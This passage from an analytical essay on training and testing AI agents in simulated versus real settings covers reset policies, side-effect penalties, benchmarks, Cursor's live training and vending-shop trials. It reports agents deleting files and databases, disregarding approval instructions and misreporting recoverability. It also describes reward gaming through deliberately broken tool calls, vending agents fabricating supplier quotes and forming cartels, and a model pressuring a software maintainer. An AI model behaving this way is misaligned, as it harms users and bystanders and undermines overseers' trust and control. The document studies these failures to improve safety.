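4. After each attempt at the task, the reset policy tries to restore the starting state, and the result improves its estimates.
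5. If it still hasn't succeeded after a set number of attempts, a person restores the environment, which is called a hard reset.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without lengthening training. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned more slowly than with ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a higher reward, probably because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

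The method assumes that the agent can fully complete the task in at least one way that still lets it return to its starting state. Paying an invoice or sending an application can't be undone, so the reset policy would block the action the user asked for. The agent also learns which states are irreversible partly by getting stuck in them, which is acceptable in a simulator, where the operator can reload the copy, but not on a company's files.

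The threshold does not account for the size of a loss. The workspace survives the shortcut 99 percent of the time, so the reset policy would approve the shortcut at a threshold of 0.4 or even 0.95. Blocking it would require a threshold above 0.99 and an estimate accurate to within a percentage point.

On a computer, the reset policy could also learn to hide traces of the agent's actions. If a reset only requires the mailbox to look as it did before, deleting a message from the sent folder counts as success, even though the recipient has read it.

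### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead lower the agent's reward according to how many possible states its actions put out of reach. Let s be the current state and s′ a baseline, for example the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. S is the set of all states, and |S| is their number. R(s; y) says how reachable state y is from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get to y eventually and 0 if it can't. The penalty is

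d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in S. The agent receives its usual reward minus β × d, and the designer chooses β.

Suppose a folder has two files, A and B, and no backups. The agent can delete files but can't recreate them. The folder has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, or neither. The agent can reach all four from the starting state.

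| Action | States still reachable | Penalty d |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All four | 0 |
| Delete B | Only A; neither | 0.5 |
| Delete both | Neither | 0.75 |

If deleted files go to a recycle bin that the agent can open, the agent can still reach every state and the penalty is 0. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 for deleting either one file or both. Krakovna and colleagues found that the cruder measure failed in the box world, because the agent can't exactly undo any push of the box. Relative reachability penalised the push into the corner more, and the agent took the longer route.

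β must be large enough to discourage the shortcut and small enough to let the agent delete a file when the user asks. The shortcut gains 0.01 in reward and destroys both files 1 percent of the time, which adds an average penalty of 0.0075β, so β must exceed 1.33. Deleting B on request earns 1 and costs 0.5β, so β must be below 2. That leaves a usable range. But with n independent files, deleting k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.999 for ten files and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. In a folder of 100 files, a β that deters the shortcut and still allows the agent to delete ten files on request must lie between 1 and 1.001. The penalty can't grow with the loss, because it counts the share of states that are lost and can never exceed 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback.

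The choice of baseline can also teach the agent bad habits. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, even one made by someone else. In one experiment, the agent took a dish off a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, since it would have broken in that world. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and looking ahead for delayed effects. They point out that doing nothing isn't always a safe comparison. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would not be penalized for any effects that the crash would also have caused.

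The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other state, and a real computer has too many states for this. A hundred files that may each be present or absent give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact form is impractical beyond grid worlds, and propose using a set of representative states. Somebody would have to choose that set, and the method would not protect a file whose loss affects none of the chosen states. Even a complete list of the computer's states would miss irreversible changes outside the computer, such as a colleague having read a message.

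### Tests of destructive actions

Several recent tests measure how readily computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, take harmful actions when given ordinary instructions. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) presents BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks in which the agent should notice a problem before it acts. One task asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guessed from the names and ran the one that deletes every file. Another task asks the agent to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a disk that holds 54. Some agents kept trying with system commands until the virtual machine could no longer start.

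A model acting as judge recorded whether each agent set out to do the undesired action and whether it finished. Across nine models, the average rates were 80.8 percent for setting out to do it and 41.3 percent for finishing.

| Model | Set out to do it | Did it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.5 percent | 45.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3 percent | 38.9 percent |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 88.8 percent | 17.7 percent |

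The small Llama model did less damage mainly because it was less able to finish its tasks. Instructing the agents to pause and reflect before every step cut the first figure from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1. Some agents stated the risk in their reasoning and went ahead anyway because the user had asked.

These models are more than a year old, and Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably triggered the behaviour, so the rates aren't estimates of how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Many of the tasks involve harm other than irreversible loss, such as false entries on a tax form.

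Newer tests also start from harmless requests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) allows vague instructions, such as preparing a directory "for a clean run", but excludes requests that explicitly ask for the destruction. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares a coding project's files before and after the agent's work and flags the run if any original file is missing without a request to remove it. That check is easy to run and catches deletion, but it would miss a leaked file. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists deletion, leaks and unauthorised messages among the unintended effects.

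An agent may also mention a doubt too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tests agents on requests where more than one record fits the user's description. In the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B carried out an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match in its final message 63 percent of the time, but by then the cancellation had gone through.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files in real use. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial work to repair, and 31 percent were easy to fix. Among reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. People are more likely to post about a permanent loss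 than about a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

### Two deletions

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, said the database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him it couldn't restore the data, but he tried a rollback himself and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the service would keep development databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

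The agent was wrong about whether its action could be undone, and Lemkin might have lost the data if he had believed it. A method that relies on the agent's estimate of reversibility, as *Leave no Trace* does, could make the same kind of error on a system where the agent has never practised restoring anything.

In the second case, from early 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, although she had told it to wait for her approval. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), Yue attributed the deletions to the agent losing that instruction when it summarised its conversation history. She had already used the agent without trouble on a small test inbox, which was effectively a sandbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise.

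Agents fairly often ignore an instruction or lose it from their context. Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the first happened in 38 and the second in 28. Training an agent to obey can reduce the first kind of failure but not the second, because in the second the agent no longer has the instruction. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that the software around the agent should record each approval as data, so that anyone can check whether a given deletion was approved. This works if the agent deletes emails through a dedicated tool. If it uses a general command, the record can show that nobody approved the command, but not which emails it removed.

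### Asking first and holding changes back

An agent can also ask a person before any action it can't undo. In the workspace, each use of the shortcut loses almost five tasks on average, so asking is worthwhile even if the interruption loses a whole task. But this works only if something recognises the dangerous action, and the person reads the question and can tell what the action will do.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often people would have to answer. They took 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent and applied a rule that requires asking a person before any compensable, hard-to-recover or irreversible action. The rule would have triggered 1,904 questions, or about 1.6 per run, and only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without one. In other runs, where planted instructions tried to misdirect the agent, the rule would have triggered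 a question before all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace. A simpler rule that required a question before every change would have caught 18. The first rule would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

People stop reading approval requests when they are frequent. In 80 of the 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' study, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *POLAR* (2026) would make requests more informative by working out how to reverse an action and showing the person those steps before they approve it.

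Zhong and colleagues' own remedy, YoloFS, keeps all of an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

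YoloFS gives a real computer something close to a sandbox's reset, but only for changes to files, so a careless habit from training does less harm there. An agent can't unread a password, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. Email and payment services could hold each message or transfer for a few minutes so that someone has time to notice a mistake.

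## Learning and testing with real people and real money

A developer can also let an agent's changes take effect on real systems and train the agent on the results. The developer then doesn't have to remember to build a host into the environment, because a real one is already there.

### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the case for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that AI models have nearly used up the human writing that can still improve them, and that imitating people can't produce knowledge people don't have. They think new data should come from the agent's interactions with its environment, because that source gets richer as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, which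 started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and produced a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

Much of the paper concerns where rewards come from. To rate a cake recipe, Silver and Sutton would ask someone who ate the cake instead of an expert who only read the recipe. They call such a signal "grounded", and their examples include exam results, profit, energy consumption and heart rate. An agent that learns from experts' ratings can't discover a method that the experts underrate. Programs that learned in simulators discovered new ways to play chess and Go, but in Silver and Sutton's view they never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short episodes, so that an agent can accept a loss now for a later gain.

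Silver and Sutton also expect safety benefits. An agent that learns in the world could notice that its behaviour causes concern or distress and change it, and people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much damage. Real trials take time, which may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and they don't promise perfect alignment.

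When an agent learns in the real world, the host on the lodging site has real income that the agent can reduce and no reset can restore. That solves only half the problem, because a person still writes the reward, and a lost booking affects training only if the developer finds out about it. Silver and Sutton list profit and sales among their grounded signals, but an agent can raise both at a stranger's expense.

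Correcting a reward by trial and error also takes time, and the errors harm people in the meantime. Suppose the developer moves the lodging agent's training to the live site. Policy B, which reserves six rooms and cancels five, starts as 1 percent of the agent's behaviour and overtakes the considerate policy A after about 77 updates. With 128 episodes per update, the agent will have followed B in about 1,450 episodes by then. Users gain about $4,400 from this, or $3 per episode, while hosts lose about $109,000 on 7,300 cancellations. The correction mechanism that Silver and Sutton sketch in most detail adjusts the reward to feedback from users, but these users benefit from B and have no reason to complain.

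### How Cursor trains on its users' work

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already trains models on live use. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

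0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15 and is worth showing, while one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25 percent. Each update has to be calculated from actions that the current version chose, so Cursor has to release every new version to users before it can train the next one. In 2025 that took 1.5 to 2 hours, with over 400 million requests a day to learn from. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher in relative terms.

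Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, posted in March 2026, give the reason for training it on live use as well. A builder can copy the computer an agent works on much more easily than the person who directs it, and a model that plays the user brings its own errors. The comparison of simulated customers with 451 real ones found the same difficulty. Each cycle at Cursor goes as follows:

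1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own coding benchmark, to catch any serious decline.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users and starts again.

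A cycle takes about five hours. Cursor tested the gains by giving different users different versions of Composer. With the new version, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-ups fell 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but their numbers come from the work Composer is meant for rather than from a simulated repair task.

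While training on real users, Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Simulators can have a similar weakness. The system that trained INTELLECT-3 drops an episode if its sandbox crashes, which would let an agent avoid a negative reward if it could cause the crash.

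Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not be marked down for code it had not written. As an invented example, suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. On a job with a 40 percent chance of success, editing earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the agent does better by asking. The question helps the user if the request is vague, but it wastes the user's time if the request is clear and just difficult, and the agent earns 0 either way. Subtracting 0.6 for every question would make the agent ask only when its chance of success is below 20 percent, but that would also discourage useful questions.

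Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward. Someone who watched only a few sessions might have mistaken the agent's questions for the caution that developers hope to teach agents to show before irreversible actions. An evaluator can test whether the questions reflect caution by checking whether the agent also asks them when the request is clear.

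Composer's developers see an advantage in such discoveries. They point out that a model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each attempt to cheat amounts to a bug report. This is a fair point about cheating that users can see. They also claim that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but this leaves out effects on people other than users.

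Suppose a user asks for a script that checks a lodging site for vacant rooms every second. The script works, the user keeps it, and the agent earns a good mark, while the site's owner pays for the traffic. If the agent adds a delay between requests to spare the owner, the user may ask for a faster version, which counts as a dissatisfied follow-up. The owner is real this time, but she gives Cursor no feedback, so her loss can't lower the reward. Harm that appears later is also missed, even when it falls on the user, because most feedback now arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer jobs to bring rarer but clearer feedback, since users will judge finished work.

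Although Cursor can train on live use, it still trains on simulated tasks. According to its May 2026 post *Composer 2.5*, the model of that name trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In some of these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must write it again so that the program's tests pass. Cursor reports that training on so many synthetic tasks also led to unexpected cheating.

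### The same shop in a simulator and in an office

Running a vending machine is one of the few jobs that exist both as a simulation and as a real test with published results. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether a model can stay coherent over a very long job. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but the agent's performance often deteriorates over time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor that lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and delays, and averages each model's score over five runs. In a third version, the Arena, several agents run competing machines.

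All of these versions score the money the agent ends up with. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer simulated shop, observes that tests of this kind judge an agent mainly by its accumulated economic outcome. In these tests, a bad purchase still affects the agent's cash months later, whereas most training environments erase such consequences at each reset.

Several Claude models made their money partly by deceit. The business magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get a better price and organised a cartel in the Arena, proposing to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers while keeping its cheap ones secret. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. It still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable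 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deceptive negotiating returned with Fable 5, which also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Claude Opus 5 later set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article rightly warns that this isn't proof of how the model would act in a live business. These results would fit a positive covariance between reward and harm, in which case training makes harm more common. But the models differ in many other ways, and no one published a run of Opus 5 with honest dealing enforced, which would show how much of the $11,182 came from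 deceit.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers roughly the first month, when the agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees who paid real money, but Andon Labs staff played the wholesalers without telling the agent, and its email tool couldn't send messages to the outside world.

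The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius charged too little. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and offered employees 25 percent off although nearly all its customers were employees. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

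| | Vending-Bench and its successors | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Among others, Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4.0 and 4.5 |
| Customers | Simulated | Anthropic staff, later also journalists |
| Suppliers | Simulated, some of them dishonest | At first Andon Labs in disguise; later suppliers found on the web, with a person checking purchases |
| Conduct towards customers | Opus 5 ignored complaints that called for refunds | Discounts, gifts and, later, more refunds |
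| Conduct towards suppliers | Invented rival quotes | No such deceit reported |
| Money | A balance in the simulator | Early losses, later mostly profitable weeks |

The AI agents running simulated shops were ruthless, while the one running a real shop gave in to customers easily. Anthropic's real shop also used older models with different instructions and had the company's own staff as customers, so the difference can't be attributed to the real setting alone. To measure the gap between simulation and reality, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with the same instructions in both. But anyone who had used the newer simulator results to plan safeguards for the office shop would have prepared for an agent that defrauded suppliers, and been surprised by customers who talked it into giving away stock.

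A second *Project Vend* report (Anthropic, 2025) covers the following months, when the shop had newer models, better software and branches in New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but this agent approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused it, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Requiring Claudius to check a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price helped more.

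Some of what happened in the office would probably never have been included in a simulator, though builders can add these situations now that they know about them. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that forbids trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job.

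The office also exposed the agent to facts about people that no one had thought to specify. Claudius charged $3.00 for a soft drink that employees could get free from a nearby staff refrigerator. Employees spent months trying to trick the agent and then lost interest, so Anthropic asked journalists at the Wall Street Journal to take over. Anthropic says it set up the project partly because simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". The project is also limited, because its customers worked for the developer and seem mostly to have enjoyed being served badly. A parent who needs medicine that a shop failed to order would react differently.

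Andon Labs has since opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and given an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions mistakes with employees' schedules and large orders that the shop didn't need. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and legal protection. It also reports that an agent at the company's café advertised a barista job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The guarantees protect the people who were hired, but not applicants who spent time on an interview with a badly calibrated agent.

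Petersson now wants to turn the operating histories of real cafés and stores into tests that evaluators can repeat, as he describes in a talk (Petersson 2026, in *Vending-Bench*). This should give simulators more of the odd events that their builders fail to imagine. A history can replay the customer who asked for onions, but it can't show how she would have responded to a different agent's offer.

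### Tests that reached people who had not agreed

The employees in Project Vend knew they were dealing with an AI agent, but two other tests in 2026 affected people who had not agreed to take part. In the July test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, the model also put pressure on a real person who maintains software that others use. In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs acted against the website of Epoch AI, a research institute, which had not agreed beforehand but later consented to more runs.

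Evaluators can defend the July test. A model that pressures a maintainer under observation would do the same to others when nobody is watching, and the Institute might have learned much less from a simulated maintainer, since language models that play people tend to be too forgiving. The Institute also has a public task, whereas a company testing its own product benefits commercially from the result. But a real person had to deal with the agent's behaviour without knowing the reason for it, and could neither refuse to take part nor ask for the test to stop.

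Epoch's later consent makes its case easier to accept, but the first runs happened without it. The consent is also weak evidence that other site owners would agree. Epoch studies AI, has staff who can interpret the results and benefits from them, whereas a host with two rooms would be left with a cancelled weekend booking.

Some evaluators will object that asking for consent first ruins the test, because a maintainer who expects an agent will be on guard. Evaluators can partly solve this by asking people to agree that an agent may approach them at some point over the next three months, explaining the details afterwards, and letting them withdraw at any time. These people will still be more suspicious than usual, so an agent that fails to manipulate them might manipulate others. Their suspicion matters much less if the test is whether the agent attempts manipulation.

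### Who pays for the realism

When a developer tests an agent live, it pays for computing and staff and keeps what it learns. Its budget doesn't include harm to other people. If it runs a test on the live lodging site to find out whether the agent harms hosts, the hosts bear any harm, and the developer gets the answer it needs.

The projects so far have handled this burden in different ways. Anthropic's own staff put up with Claudius, and a person checked its purchases. Andon Labs guaranteed wages at its shop, so employees don't lose pay when the agent has a bad month. Cursor's users deal with each new version's errors, but they also get a better model if the training works. The maintainer who dealt with Mythos 5 also carried a burden, with no reported benefit in return.

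A workable rule would require developers to compensate outsiders for losses their tests cause. The developer would set aside a fund, give everyone the agent contacts a way to reach a person, and tell them afterwards what happened. Claims on the fund would also improve the measurement by revealing losses that the reward missed. They would understate the total, since a guest who finds a room taken doesn't know that an agent was holding it. Money also can't undo a leaked address or a frightening message, so agents need to practise avoiding such actions in a sandbox before live tests.

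### How many clean runs are enough

In the July search of Anthropic's records, models had got into outside organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model does this less often. If every run independently has the chance q of an incident, then n runs in a row will be clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The developer can rule out the rate q with 95 percent confidence once this probability falls below 5 percent. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the number of clean runs needed is about

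n = 3 / q.

For q = 1/23,501, that means about 70,500 runs without a single incident.

The test would probably need more than 70,500 clean runs. With only six events, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 64,000 to one in 10,800, and ruling out the lower rate would take about 192,000 clean runs. The runs also weren't independent, since four of the six events affected the same company. Repeating one exercise 70,500 times would provide little evidence about other exercises, and a valid comparison would require the new model to face the same conditions, including an unintended internet connection.

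A developer also has to decide what to do when a good model fails the test. A new model ten times safer than the old ones would still have an incident in the 70,500 runs about 26 percent of the time. A test with no incidents only sets an upper limit on the incident rate. At one million runs a day, a rate just under one in 23,501 would still mean about 42 incidents every day. Showing that a million runs will bring fewer than one incident on average takes about three million runs without an incident.

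All of this assumes that someone would notice an incident. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of them, the requirement becomes

n = 3 / (q × d).

If d is 10 percent, the 70,500 runs needed become 705,000. Anthropic's first search missed a January incident, so d is below 1 even for a developer that looks for incidents. For harm to hosts on the lodging clone, d is 0, because nobody there can lose income. Every run is clean whether the agent would harm one real host in a million tasks or five in every task, so no number of clean runs on the clone gives any evidence about how often the agent would harm real hosts.

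Moving all 70,500 runs to the live site would be a poor solution, because hosts would lose about $5.3 million during the test if the agent followed policy B. A developer could discover a habit like that with far fewer runs, since ten live tasks would already include 50 cancellations. Simulators make it practical to search for rare harm to the people they represent, and a few live tasks can reveal frequent harm to people the simulators leave out. Neither method will find rare harm to those left out, which a developer can find only by releasing the agent gradually and keeping good records.

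### Releasing an agent in stages

A staged release gives the agent a little more freedom each time the evidence supports it. The stages below are for the lodging agent. The numbers are illustrative, and a different agent would need different ones.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who can be affected | Limit on losses | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search the live site and propose a room; a person books it | The user, and a site owner who has agreed | No payments; a ceiling on page requests | 100 |
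| Agreed hosts | Hold one reservation at a time and pay for it | Hosts who signed up and receive $15 for each cancellation | $300 per booking; $4,500 for hosts | 300 |
| Any host, few users | The same, anywhere on the platform | Ordinary hosts, who can reach a person and claim compensation | The same per booking; a weekly total for claims | 1,000 |
| General use | The same, with more users each month | Everyone on the platform | A spending limit for each user; a standing fund for hosts | Continuous |

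Before the first stage, the developer writes down what the clone predicts for each measure it cares about, including those the clone can't represent. At the end of every stage, the developer measures the sim-to-real gap for each one. Suppose the agent succeeds in 96 percent of tasks on the clone and in 88 percent of the 300 tasks with agreed hosts. The gap is 8 points, plus or minus about 4, which is large enough to investigate. Suppose the hosts also report an average loss of $4 per task. The clone predicted a net value of $48 per task, but the real value is 0.88 × $50 − $4 = $40. Of the $8 difference, $4 comes from failed bookings, which better training might fix, and $4 comes from the hosts' losses. The clone predicted nothing about hosts, so the developer should add them to the clone, or at least to the scoring, before going on.

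A cap on the agent's spending doesn't limit what others can lose. An agent that can spend only $300 could still cancel on 50 hosts. In the table, the agent can hold only one reservation at a time, and the developer would also limit it to one cancellation per task. At $15 per cancellation, 300 tasks can then cost the agreed hosts at most $4,500, so the fund is that size. Software around the agent should enforce these limits, since an instruction can drop out of the agent's context. Actions without a price, such as publishing something or sending a guest's personal details, should wait for a person's approval in every stage until the developer has separate evidence about them.

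The size of each step follows from the sample-size rule. After n tasks without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of m tasks could bring up to 3m/n incidents. Going from 300 tasks to 1,000 could bring up to ten, and doubling the number of tasks could bring up to six. Because a clean stage doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe, the developer should agree in advance to stop at the first serious incident. The harm that follows then depends mostly on how quickly someone notices, which is a reason to call a sample of hosts each week instead of waiting for complaints.

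If an incident happens, the developer returns to the clone, adds whoever was harmed, trains or instructs the agent differently, and restarts the stage with the count at zero. The count should also reset for a new model or system prompt, since OpenAI found that its production instructions could change the rate of misconduct by a factor of 100. This makes staged release hard to combine with training on live use. An agent that changes every five hours, as Composer can, needs heavy traffic to complete 300 tasks without an incident under the same policy. A developer could freeze the policy during a stage and train on the collected records afterwards. To avoid waiting, it could instead release each update only to agreed hosts and keep serving everyone else with the older version.

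Hosts who have agreed to take part are probably more patient than others, and their answers will make the agent look better than it is, so the stage with ordinary hosts can't be skipped. Other guests can't sign up, since nobody knows in advance who will search for a room while the agent is holding it. But the platform can count the searches that would have shown the room during those hours, and the developer can ask for that count at every stage.
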